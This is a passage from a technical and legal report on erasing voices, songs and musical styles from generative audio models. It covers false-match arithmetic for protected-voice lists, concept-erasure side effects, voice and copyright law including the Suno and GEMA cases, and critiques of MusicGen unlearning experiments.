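The number of people affected depends on how often a system mistakes someone else for an erased speaker. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of face matching, defines the false match rate as the share of pairs of different people whose similarity reaches a set threshold. The strictest setting it reports is a false match rate of 0.1 per cent. A filter, or a steering method such as TruS, needs an explicit threshold of this kind. A retrained generator has none, but it can make the same mistake.

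If p is the false match rate, K is the number of protected voices and errors are independent, the chance that a user matches at least one protected voice is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a service has 10 million users who each want to clone their own voice. With one protected voice and a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, about 10,000 users match it. With 1,000 protected voices, each user's chance of matching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so about 6.3 million users match someone on the list.

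| Protected voices | Users affected, false match rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |

If a system protects 1,000 voices and should falsely match no more than 1 per cent of users, it can make only about one false match per 100,000 comparisons, or 0.001 per cent. A threshold that strict would miss more recordings of the protected people. If the scores in Kim and colleagues' measurements followed bell curves, a threshold of about 0.43 would give a false match rate of 0.1 per cent and miss about 5 per cent of same-person comparisons. Lowering the rate to 0.001 per cent would require a threshold of about 0.56, which would miss a quarter of them. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from only 100 pairs of each kind. Comparing each clip with several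 recordings of the protected person should reduce the misses.

### When the same people are matched repeatedly

Errors are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, the same 10,000 users would match every protected voice, and the number affected would stay at 10,000 however long the list became. Correlation changes how matches are spread among users but not their expected number, which for 1,000 protected voices is one per user.

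Suppose a verifier handles one accent badly, and 10 per cent of users have that accent. Their false match rate is 0.91 per cent and everyone else's is 0.01 per cent, so the average is 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 protected voices, almost everyone with the accent falsely matches at least one, compared with 9.5 per cent of other users. Overall, 19 per cent of users match, rather than the 63 per cent that would match if everyone had the average rate, but almost nobody with the accent can clone their own voice.

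Sholokhov and colleagues estimate that a verifier would accept the closest of 100,000 strangers only about half the time. If the errors were independent and the same verifier picked the closest stranger, it would almost certainly accept that stranger, so the estimate suggests that errors cluster.

*Fair-Gate* (2026) describes systematic differences in verifier performance between groups, especially between the sexes, when everyone has the same threshold. One cause it identifies is that the verifier learns shortcuts that work better for one sex than the other. Another is that the speaker vector mixes information about sex and identity, so forcing the verifier to ignore sex can also remove cues that distinguish individuals.

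*VoxTubeS* (2026), which trains verifiers on synthetic speech, compares error rates for women and men and across ten sets of accented speech. It uses the score

fairness = 1 − (0.95·ΔFAR + 0.05·ΔFRR)

where FAR is the false acceptance rate (here the same as the false match rate), FRR is the rate of wrongly rejecting the right person, and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest group. This score can hide a gap that matters for removal. If false acceptance ranges from 0.1 to 1 per cent between groups and false rejection is equal, the score is 0.991, close to the perfect score of 1. But with 1,000 protected voices, 63 per cent of the best-placed group would match someone, compared with almost everyone in the worst-placed group.

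Age could also matter, because voices change over a lifetime, but *Fair-Gate* focuses on sex and *VoxTubeS* on sex and accent. A developer would need false match rates for each age group, measured at the threshold the service will use.

### Neighbouring concepts in image generators

Damage to things that resemble the erased target is easier to study in image generators, where similar concepts have names. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests models after the removal of "cat". The models should no longer draw a kitten or a tabby but should still draw a lynx, a tiger or a panther. The paper found significant damage to such similar concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found more damage to concepts closer to the erased one.

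Lee, Mai and colleagues measured this by erasing the style "Abstractionism" from Stable Diffusion. The closer another style's text embedding was to that of the erased style, the worse the model drew it. They trace the damage to the matrices that turn each concept's embedding into vectors for cross-attention. Let E(c*) be the embedding of the erased concept, E(c) that of a neighbour, and ΔW the change that removal makes to one of these matrices. The neighbour's vector then shifts by

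ΔW·E(c) = ΔW·E(c*) + ΔW·(E(c) − E(c*))

If the two embeddings are close, the last term is small, so the neighbour shifts almost as much as the target.

Their remedy is to ask a language model for related concepts and remove from each update any part that lies along those concepts' embeddings. This retained related styles and objects best among the methods they compared. CORTIS uses the same kind of projection to protect earlier removals. However, the projection leaves less room to erase a target that is very close to its neighbours. If one neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the target, 44 per cent of the target's length lies outside the protected direction. At 0.99, only 14 per cent does. A voice generator that protected a very similar voice in this way might barely be able to remove the target voice.

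The substitute a model learns to produce in place of an erased concept also affects neighbouring concepts. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues erased ten concepts and varied only what the model learned to draw instead. Substitutes far from the target erased it well but harmed its neighbours most, while substitutes that overlapped with the target did less harm but erased it less completely. The best compromise was a sibling concept, such as another breed of dog in place of a corgi.

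SELECT uses one sibling as the substitute and sets the erasure method to preserve other siblings. On nine objects, this reduced recognition of the erased target to 0.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 35.6 per cent with a generic substitute. Recognition of neighbours was 92.5 per cent, compared with 91.6 per cent with the generic substitute, so the main benefit was stronger erasure.

Zhang and colleagues didn't use their neighbour lists when erasing many celebrities, because one celebrity's neighbour might also be due for removal. Similar conflicts could arise when many people opt out of voice cloning, in addition to the crowding that Lertpetchpun and colleagues suspect in StyleTTS2. Using a sibling as the substitute has another drawback for voices, because the generator would produce a voice that resembles the erased one and perhaps belongs to a real person. Teacher-guided unlearning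 uses random voices, which avoids favouring any one substitute, but the image results suggest that distant substitutes may harm sound-alikes more.

Arc2Face, a face generator, is a closer comparison because it receives identity as a vector from a face recogniser rather than as a name. *PIU* (Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues) removed 50 people from it, each in a separate run. The method trained the model on blends of each person's face vectors so that it would forget a region around the person, not just particular photographs. For retained people, it penalised any difference between the new model's predictions and the original's.

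With PIU's penalty, similarity to retained faces fell only from 0.75 to 0.72, while a rival method without such a penalty reduced it to 0.44. In a smaller test without the penalty, PIU made retained faces drift towards the substitute's face. But Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues didn't choose the retained faces for their likeness to the erased ones, so a look-alike could fare much worse than the average.

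*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept mostly damaged similar concepts, but "bell cote" and "oboe" were sensitive to the erasure of any concept. If some voices are similarly sensitive, testing only voices like the erased speaker's would miss the damage to them.

### Two people with a claim to one voice

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict useful speech generation for others who sound similar. They present this as a conflict between privacy and wider benefits but don't propose a way to resolve it.

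Suppose Anna asks for her voice to be removed from a generator. Her sister Beth, who sounds almost the same, is losing her speech to an illness and wants a synthetic copy of her own voice. If the generator can't copy Beth's voice, Anna's request has prevented Beth from getting that copy. If it can, an impersonator can use a clip of Beth to produce speech that Anna's family would take for Anna's. This would be possible even if the generator could distinguish the sisters perfectly, because the impersonator doesn't need a recording of Anna.

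Anna can argue that fraud in her name could do serious and lasting harm, and that a narrow boundary is easy to get around. An impersonator could search public recordings for a stranger who sounds like her and clone that person instead. Beth can argue that the voice is equally hers and that she never agreed to give it up. The 10,000 strangers in the earlier calculation could say the same, and many of them may not know why the generator fails to copy them.

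Anna's argument is weak against most of those strangers, because many of them probably match her voice only by the verifier's measure. A clone of such a voice wouldn't fool anyone who knows her, so blocking it would hardly protect her. The argument is strong only against people whom listeners would confuse with her. Their voices are the closest to hers, a group the VoiceBox test barely covered, and finding them would require listeners as well as a verifier.

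Mistakes are also harder to correct in a retrained model. A service that checks reference recordings could make an exception for Beth once its operator knows who she is. A retrained model has the boundary between erased and retained voices in its weights, so Beth would hear a stranger's voice. The developer could include her recordings among the retained speakers during training, but would have to know about her before releasing the model.

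## What the law protects in a voice, a song and a style

A singer who wants her voice removed from a generator and a label that wants an album removed would rely on different laws. Copyright protects songs and recordings. Other rights, which vary by country and by American state, protect voices. Someone who wants a musical style removed has almost no legal basis for the request.

### Two copyrights in a track and none in its style

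A released track usually has two copyrights. One covers the composition (the melody, harmony and words) and normally belongs to the songwriter or a publisher. The other covers the recording (the particular sounds the performers and producers captured) and normally belongs to a label. Neither covers the style, so anyone may write a new song that sounds like nineties rock. American copyright law excludes ideas and methods, and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, likewise protects expression but not ideas.

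The American right in a recording is especially narrow. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, as printed in Justia's *1994 U.S. Code* (1994), limits it to the "actual sounds fixed in the recording" and excludes independent recordings of other sounds, even if they imitate the original. University of Oregon's textbook chapter *Sound Recordings* discusses these as soundalike recordings. A band can re-record a hit note for note without infringing the label's copyright, though it still needs a licence for the composition.

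Copyright in a recording does not seem to cover clones of the recorded voice. In Lehrman v. Lovo (2025), two voice actors sued a company that sold clones of their voices. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claim that the clones infringed the copyright in the actors' recordings, but let them pursue claims under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws.

A music generator that reproduces a memorised track almost exactly is a harder case. The recording right also covers copies that "indirectly" recapture the original sounds, so labels can argue that such output isn't an independent recording.

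### Where feel ends and expression begins

The composition right does cover imitation, but how much resemblance infringes it is often unclear. In the best-known example, Williams v. Gaye, Marvin Gaye's family said that "Blurred Lines", a 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, copied Gaye's 1977 song "Got to Give It Up". Thicke and Williams replied that they had only borrowed the feel of an era.

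The trial judge limited the family's copyright to the sheet music that Gaye's publisher had deposited, so the jury didn't hear his original recording. The two sides' experts disagreed about whether the melodies, bass lines and keyboard parts were alike. The jury found infringement in 2015, and the final award was about $5.3 million plus half of the song's future songwriting and publishing income.

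In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict 2–1. The majority relied largely on the deference appeals courts owe juries and said it was not protecting a groove. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, finding no real similarity in melody, harmony or rhythm. She wrote that the decision let the family copyright a musical style.

Another appeals court was stricter in 2024, when it held in a case about Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" and another Gaye hit, "Let's Get It On", that a common chord progression combined with a common rhythm was not original enough to protect. This makes a claim based on feel alone look weak, but a developer who wants to remove one song from a generator can't predict which resemblances a jury would count.

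### When imitating a singer is unlawful

In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency got permission to use the song, hired one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Copyright law allowed this, but in Midler v. Ford (1988) the Ninth Circuit held that California law forbids deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

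Waits v. Frito-Lay (1992) applied this rule to a snack commercial in which a singer performed a new jingle in imitation of Tom Waits, who refused to do advertisements. The jury awarded Waits about $2.4 million for the imitation of his voice. On appeal, the defendants argued that the trial judge should have told the jurors more clearly that copying a style is lawful. The Ninth Circuit considered the instructions sufficient, because the jurors could find for Waits only if people who knew his voice had believed he was singing, and not if the singer had merely reminded them of him.

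These cases don't help most victims of voice cloning, who aren't famous and whose voices don't appear in advertisements. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects everyone's voice and covers simulations as well as real recordings. Anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission can also be held liable. That might cover a model trained to imitate one singer, but it less obviously covers F5-TTS, which copies any voice a user supplies.

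### The NO FAKES Act and Denmark's bill

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right throughout the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

According to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*, the NO FAKES Act would give every individual a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, which they could license to others. People and companies that produce or distribute an unauthorised replica would be liable, as would platforms that knowingly host one. The bill has exceptions for uses such as news reporting and parody. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that the right could last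 up to 70 years after death and that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work. Three senators raised free-speech concerns and may want changes, and Ted Cruz mentioned political satire.

Denmark's law is also still a proposal. The 2025 draft, translated into English in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), had a start date of 31 March 2026, but the government didn't introduce a bill before the general election. The new culture minister introduced one, L 49, on 8 October 2026. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reports that it went to committee after its first reading on 22 October, with a planned start of 1 January 2027 if parliament passes it. Cyprus's parliament has already passed a comparable right, according to Philenews' *Ρύθμιση των deepfakes με νόμο*.

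IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* explains that a Danish bill would ban publishing realistic imitations of an identifiable person's voice, appearance or movements without consent. This protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. A separate provision would protect performers against imitations of their performances. Satire would be exempt unless it amounted to seriously harmful misinformation.

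The bill covers making imitations available to the public, so it doesn't forbid all private cloning. It might not cover a fraudster who phones one family with a cloned voice, although fraud is already a crime. The bill also doesn't appear to give people a right to demand changes to the generator itself.

### The labels against Suno and Udio

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio, which run music generators, for copying the labels' recordings to train their models. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*, Suno admitted in its answer to the complaint that it had used tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included" some of the labels' own. Its main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

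The labels cited outputs that resembled famous songs as evidence of copying, but they didn't claim that the outputs themselves infringed. Section 114(b) would have made that claim harder. Independent artists who are also suing Suno do object to the outputs. *Suno Loses Bid To Dismiss Artists' AI Copyright Claims* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let them proceed with their claim that Suno created unauthorised derivative works. The ruling means only that the claim survived an early challenge.

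Universal, Warner and Sony each sued the same two companies, and three of those six disputes have ended in licensing deals. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Sony is still suing Udio. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*, the judge limited that case to 333 recordings.

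Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. On 18 September 2026 they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per recording, Suno could owe about $9 billion. On 30 October Suno asked the court to pause this suit until the judge in the first one rules on fair use (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). By then, more than two years had passed since the labels first sued.

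The second suit concerns v6, Suno's newest set of models. Suno says it trained v6 on licensed music and on its users' interactions, including their creations. Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* reports that the labels object to the training on user interactions. Users made their creations with older models, which had learned from the labels' recordings, so the labels argue that v6 still benefits from the original copying.

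Suno stopped supporting its older models when it released v6. Warner and Suno had announced with their settlement that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and then deprecate the existing ones. The contract isn't public, so it is unclear whether Warner could have forced Suno to do this. Suno could also end support for the models without deleting their weights.

Under its deal with Universal, Udio stopped users from downloading their songs and agreed to add filters while it prepared a licensed service. Neither company announced that it would try to remove particular recordings from an existing model.

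American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of the articles used to make them. Whether a trained model counts as either would be disputed, and the courts hearing the labels' cases haven't reached that question.

### GEMA's two wins in Munich

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA against OpenAI over nine German song lyrics. GEMA licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, so its cases concern compositions, not recordings. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court objected both to the language models memorising the lyrics and to the lyrics appearing in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has appealed.

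The same chamber ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026, in a case about six well-known songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". The published judgment, LG München I (2026), describes how GEMA's staff and lawyers tested Suno versions 3.5 and 4. They entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", without specifying a melody or harmony. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reports that GEMA showed the results largely matched the originals in melody, harmony and rhythm.

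GEMA entered the same prompt into Suno 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and only four times for "Mambo No. 5". Suno makes two recordings per prompt, and GEMA chose the one that showed the infringement most clearly, so the numbers don't show how often an ordinary user would get a copy. But lyrics alone leave a composer a great deal of freedom, so the melodies must have come from somewhere other than the prompt.

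The judges concluded that the songs were stored in the model. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), they compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses detail but still contains a copy. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

The Munich judges also applied American law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and rejected the company's fair use defence, as PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* explains. American judges don't have to follow that ruling. Other rightsholders may not be able to bring a similar case, because only collecting societies can bring claims about foreign training to a German court in this way, as Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in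 Germany* notes.

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the songs in the United States to train a model, storing them in Germany as a model's parameters, offering such a model in Germany, and reproducing or publishing the infringing outputs. For "Mambo No. 5", the order covers only the refrain. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The ruling was open to appeal, and Suno said it was considering one.

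Of all these rulings and agreements, the storage order comes closest to requiring a developer to change a trained model. It doesn't specify how Suno must comply, so Suno could retrain without the songs, try to remove them from the weights, buy a licence, or stop storing and offering the model in Germany. A filter on the outputs wouldn't be enough, because the songs would still be in the weights. GEMA made the same objection to the safeguards that Suno said it had added.

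Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* argues that Suno must in practice stop using GEMA's whole repertoire unless it gets a licence. The order names only six songs, but GEMA could presumably bring the same case about others.

### What each right would ask of a removal method

Removal of a melody would have to work whatever instruments or voice the generator uses, because the composition right covers the melody however it is performed. It would also have to work when a user types in the full lyrics and tries more than a hundred times. If other courts adopt the Munich judges' reasoning, the developer would need to remove the song from the weights as well as the outputs. The generator should keep the chord progressions and rhythms that the song shares with thousands of others.

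In the United States, a label's recording right would only require a generator to stop reproducing the recording's actual sounds in its outputs. The generator could still produce a new performance in a similar arrangement, subject to the composer's rights.

The labels object mainly to the copying that took place before and during training, which removal can't undo. Even a new model might not satisfy them if it learned from the old one's outputs, as they allege v6 did. Teacher-guided unlearning, which Kim and colleagues used on VoiceBox, also trains on speech generated by the original model. If a court accepts the labels' argument, a developer who used such a method to remove recordings could face the same objection.

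Rights in a voice depend on whom listeners think they hear and on what the speaker or publisher does with the result. The jury in Waits's case had to decide whether people who knew him would believe he was singing, which a speaker verifier doesn't measure. Most of the removal experiments would therefore need listening tests with people who know the erased speaker to show that a method meets this standard.

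Removing a voice from the weights would block uses that the law allows, such as satire or a recording the singer has licensed, because a generator can't predict how a user will use a clip. It could also affect people who simply sound similar. Midler's former backing singer was free to sing in her own voice, but the deliberate imitation of Midler was unlawful. Consent can change too, and the Danish bill would let people withdraw it for future publication. When consent changes, a provider can adjust a filter or a steering method such as TruS much more easily than it can retrain a model.

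Copyright gives nobody the right to have a style removed, although a contract could. After the National Music Publishers' Association agreed a licensing deal with Udio in June 2026, its president, David Israelite, described Udio as letting people reimagine music "using the distinct styles of songwriters and artists". Publishers can therefore negotiate payment for a service that offers styles, even though they couldn't forbid others to copy those styles. A developer who agreed to remove Tom Waits's style would be doing more than copyright requires, but a developer who kept it would still have to make sure that the generated voice didn't sound like his.

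## Trying to make MusicGen forget part of its training music

Developers have no tested way to remove a musician's style from a generator. The closest experiment is in *No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tried to make MusicGen forget roughly 500 of its training tracks. Afterward, the model still produced much the same kind of music from those tracks' descriptions, but its output on a separate test collection got much worse.

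Two members of the team, Jinju Kim and Jong Hwan Ko, had also worked on the VoiceBox study. The team presented *No Encore* at a workshop on AI for music. They call it the first study of unlearning in text-to-music generation and describe the results as preliminary.

### Five hundred tracks from a stock library

The experiment used MusicGen-small, which has 300 million parameters. Copet and colleagues trained MusicGen on about 400,000 tracks, of which 365,000 were instrumentals from Pond5, a website that sells royalty-free music. Kim and colleagues randomly picked about 500 Pond5 tracks for the model to forget, or about one in 800 of its training tracks. They don't report checking that each one was in the training data, and some may not have been if Pond5's catalogue has changed since 2023.

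To test what remained, they used MusicCaps, a collection of about 5,500 ten-second clips described by expert musicians. MusicGen had never trained on these clips.

They tried two methods. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the 500 tracks. It had already failed on VoiceBox, where it was called negative gradient. MusicGen's loss for each codec token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Like VoiceBox's loss, this loss has no upper limit.

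Random labelling trains the model as usual but pairs each of the 500 descriptions with a random target, so that the model stops linking the description to its track. Kim and colleagues don't specify whether these targets are other pieces of music or random tokens. If they are other tracks from the 500, the model still learns to produce that music, but in response to the wrong descriptions. If they are random tokens, the model learns to produce noise.

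With six tracks per step, the 10,000 steps of gradient ascent went through the 500 tracks about 120 times, and the 1,000 steps of random labelling went through them about 12 times. Kim and colleagues stopped there because the loss exploded with further training. The stopping points therefore show how long each method could run before the model broke down, which may be unrelated to when it forgot the tracks. As they describe the methods, neither included training on music the model should keep.

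### What the three measures compare

Fréchet Audio Distance compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A network named VGGish turns each clip into a vector. The software then computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes the spread, for each set. The distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each vector had only one number, this would reduce to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Real clips with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 would then be 1 + 1 = 2 away from generated clips with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. A lower distance suggests more realistic sound. Since the formula compares whole sets, the distance stays the same if two prompts swap outputs.

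The second measure is KL divergence over sound classes. A classifier gives the original track and the generated clip probabilities for labels such as "piano" and "drums". If p is the original's probability for a label and q the generated clip's, the divergence is

Σ p·log(p/q)

If the original scores 0.8 for piano and 0.2 for drums, and the generated clip scores 0.5 for each, the divergence is 0.8·ln(1.6) + 0.2·ln(0.4), or about 0.19. A clip with the same scores as the original would have a divergence of 0, even if its melody were different.

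The CLAP score measures how well a generated clip matches its text description. CLAP turns the description and the clip into vectors in the same space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors.

Kim and colleagues count a higher distance, a higher KL divergence and a lower CLAP score on the 500 tracks as signs of forgetting, and they want the opposite on MusicCaps.

| Model | Distance, 500 tracks | KL, 500 tracks | CLAP, 500 tracks | Distance, MusicCaps | KL, MusicCaps | CLAP, MusicCaps |
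|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.334 | 1.229 | 0.349 | 4.905 | 1.445 | 0.280 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.866 | 1.158 | 0.351 | 9.458 | 1.777 | 0.226 |
| Random labelling | 3.875 | 1.227 | 0.320 | 9.933 | 1.696 | 0.239 |

### Worse sound, much the same knowledge

Both methods raised the distance by about 0.5 on the 500 tracks and by 4.6 and 5.0 on MusicCaps, about nine times as much. They therefore did most of their damage to music they were supposed to preserve.

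A rise of 0.5 may not mean that the music sounds worse. Copet and colleagues report a distance of 3.1 for MusicGen-small on MusicCaps, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 4.9 before any unlearning, so differences in set-up can shift the score by 1.8. The distance also doesn't always match listeners' ratings. In Copet and colleagues' tests, the largest MusicGen had a worse distance than the smallest (3.8 compared with 3.1), but listeners rated its quality higher (84.8 out of 100 compared with 78.4).

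The damage on MusicCaps is more convincing because all three measures got worse, but without a listening test it is less certain how bad the music sounds. Riffusion, an older generator, had a distance of 14.8 on MusicCaps, yet Copet and colleagues' listeners rated it 79.3, about the same as MusicGen-small.

The other two measures suggest that gradient ascent removed little knowledge of the 500 tracks. A model that had forgotten this kind of music should choose the wrong instruments or genre more often and match the descriptions less well. But after gradient ascent, the KL divergence improved slightly and the CLAP score hardly changed. Only the measure of realism got worse. Kim and colleagues also conclude that the model produces less natural music but still relies on what it learned before.

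Random labelling lowered the CLAP score on the 500 tracks from 0.349 to 0.320. But the score fell further on MusicCaps, from 0.280 to 0.239, so the method seems to have weakened the link between text and music in general. The KL divergence fell by only 0.002, which is too little to support the conclusion Kim and colleagues draw from it, that random labelling erased only a limited set of concepts.

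### What deleting the tracks would have done

Kim and colleagues treat worse output on the 500 tracks as success. They didn't compare the result with a MusicGen trained without those tracks, which is the usual test of whether data has been removed. Such a model would probably produce almost the same music from the tracks' descriptions as the original MusicGen, because more than 364,000 other Pond5 tracks would remain in its training data.

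*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) reports an image experiment that supports this. An image generator retrained from scratch without a random 40 per cent of its data produced very similar pictures to the original's from the same random seeds. Leaving out 0.1 per cent of MusicGen's tracks should change much less. By that standard, the original model's distance of 3.33 was already about right, and unlearning moved it further from the target.

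Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, made a similar comparison with MusicGen itself. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks, generated 480 clips, and estimated each segment's influence on each clip. They then deleted the 3,000 segments with the most influence on one prompt's clips in particular, and fine-tuned the original model again without them. As a control, they deleted 3,000 segments at random.

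In MusicGen-small, deleting the influential segments made each token in the prompt's clips about 0.7 per cent less likely on average (a drop of about 0.007 in log-probability), relative to related clips and after subtracting the effect of the random deletion. Ten seconds of music contain 2,000 tokens, so these reductions compound for an exact copy, but a style doesn't depend on reproducing an exact sequence. The test also removed only what fine-tuning had added and left MusicGen's original training untouched.

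Han and colleagues' results also suggest that it would be difficult to choose which tracks to delete to remove a style. They sorted the clips into 12 groups, putting together clips that were influenced by similar training segments. In MusicGen-small, two clips from the same group shared a genre 10 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent by chance. So the tracks that shape the model's jazz probably include many that nobody would label as jazz.

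### Unlearning one track at a time

Gradient ascent can be used on a music model without ruining it. A few months before *No Encore*, *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) used a restrained version to find out which training tracks influenced an output. *No Encore* therefore wasn't the first paper to apply unlearning to a text-to-music model, though it may be the first to study removal requests.

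Their generator was a diffusion model that they had trained on 115,000 tracks. If θ₀ is the original weights, N the number of training tracks, L the loss on the track to be removed and F the Fisher information, the new weights are

θ = θ₀ + (1/N)·F⁻¹·∇L

Dividing by F makes smaller changes to the weights that matter most to the training data as a whole. Suppose two weights have the same gradient, but F is 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The second weight changes 100 times as much.

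Choi and colleagues tested this on 40 varied tracks, removing each one separately with a single small step. Each time, the loss rose more on the removed track than on any other training track. The model's overall quality score stayed at 110.5. The 100 most affected tracks had an average CLAP similarity of 0.66 to the removed one, compared with 0.26 for the 100 least affected, so the side effects were mostly on similar music.

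The method was sensitive to details unrelated to musical content. The software padded short tracks with silence to about two minutes. When Choi and colleagues didn't exclude the padding, the model unlearned silence too, and the removed track ranked only about 6,600th by how much the unlearning affected it.

This is better evidence of precision than of removal. The most affected track can still change very little, and the model may still produce something close to it after one step.

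More steps would need some way to keep the loss from exploding. When Serrà and colleagues make their image generator unlearn a picture, they also continue training on the original data, and they cap the loss on the picture at the level of an untrained network:

L(training data) − 0.2·min(L(picture), L(untrained))

Training stops when the loss on the picture reaches 95 per cent of the cap. MusicGen chooses each token from a table of 2,048, so a natural cap would be ln(2048), or about 7.6, which is the loss when every token is given equal probability. Neither *No Encore* nor Choi and colleagues used such a cap.

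### Testing the removal of one artist's style

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of removing one artist's style from a text-to-music model. *Human Made, Human Paid*, published on The Trichordist, argues that no widely accepted method can guarantee the complete removal of one recording or artist from today's largest music models. The site campaigns for musicians' rights, but the published experiments don't contradict this claim.

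*No Encore* couldn't answer this question because its 500 tracks are a random mixture of artists and styles, with little in common that a model could forget while keeping the rest of what it learned. A test would need an artist whose style the model can clearly produce before unlearning. Researchers could create one by fine-tuning MusicGen on one musician's tracks under an invented name that appears nowhere else in the training data. They could then train a second copy without those tracks and compare it with the first model after unlearning.

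The artists to be retained should also come from the training data, and some should sound like the erased one. MusicCaps has different music from Pond5, described by different people, so the poor scores on it may partly reflect unfamiliar prompts. Testing the unlearned model on other Pond5 tracks would have shown whether unlearning affected the 500 more than the rest of the catalogue. Copet and colleagues also have a set of 528 tracks by artists absent from the training data, which could be used to test whether the model still handles new music from similar sources.

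Image researchers already have a suitable test. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) uses 100 artists whose styles the model should lose and 100 whose styles it should keep. Its main score is the average match between picture and prompt for retained artists, minus the average for erased ones. One method, ESD-u, scored 19.55 for retained artists and 19.66 for erased ones, so it damaged both groups about equally. Zhang and colleagues tried five wordings for each artist, such as "Art inspired by" and "A famous artwork by", with five random seeds each. This checks whether a style returns when the user rephrases the prompt.

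Applying the same subtraction to *No Encore*'s CLAP scores gives −0.069 for the original model, −0.125 after gradient ascent and −0.081 after random labelling. The original model's value means little because the two collections differ, but both methods lowered it, whereas selective removal would have raised it.

Some music generators also accept lyrics, which can point to an artist without naming one. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave the song generator ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, after disguising any mention of the artist's name. A probe identified the right artist 34 per cent of the time from the activations of the network that processes the lyrics. Another classifier identified the right artist from the finished audio 11 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for random guessing. Some of what distinguishes the artists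 therefore reaches the music, although this doesn't show that listeners would recognise them. A test on a generator that accepts lyrics should include the erased artist's lyrics as well as prompts that describe the style.

CLAP would be a poor way to measure the results. The classifier reached 11 per cent accuracy with vectors from MuQ-MuLan, a network trained specifically on music, but only 4 per cent with CLAP's vectors for the same audio. Even with MuQ-MuLan, its accuracy was only 45 per cent on the artists' real recordings, so listeners who know the artist would need to judge the music too.

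None of *No Encore*'s three measures can detect a copied melody. A generated clip could repeat a Pond5 tune note for note on another instrument, and its KL divergence would still suggest that the model had forgotten the track. Vohra and colleagues compared generated songs with the originals using a version-matching model, which recognises different recordings of the same song. A removal test could use the same method, but should report melody and style separately, since copyright covers melody but not style. *ARIA* (2026) similarly argues that a single score for tracing outputs to training tracks can't serve as evidence when courts distinguish ideas from their expression.

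Removing a style may also require changing more of the model than removing a single object or person. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) compared what happens inside an image generator when researchers erase artists' styles, objects and celebrities. Erasing a style depended on more of the model's components, and the few most important ones accounted for less of the effect. If MusicGen works the same way, editing one small part would leave much of the style behind.

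## Finding musical styles among a model's internal features

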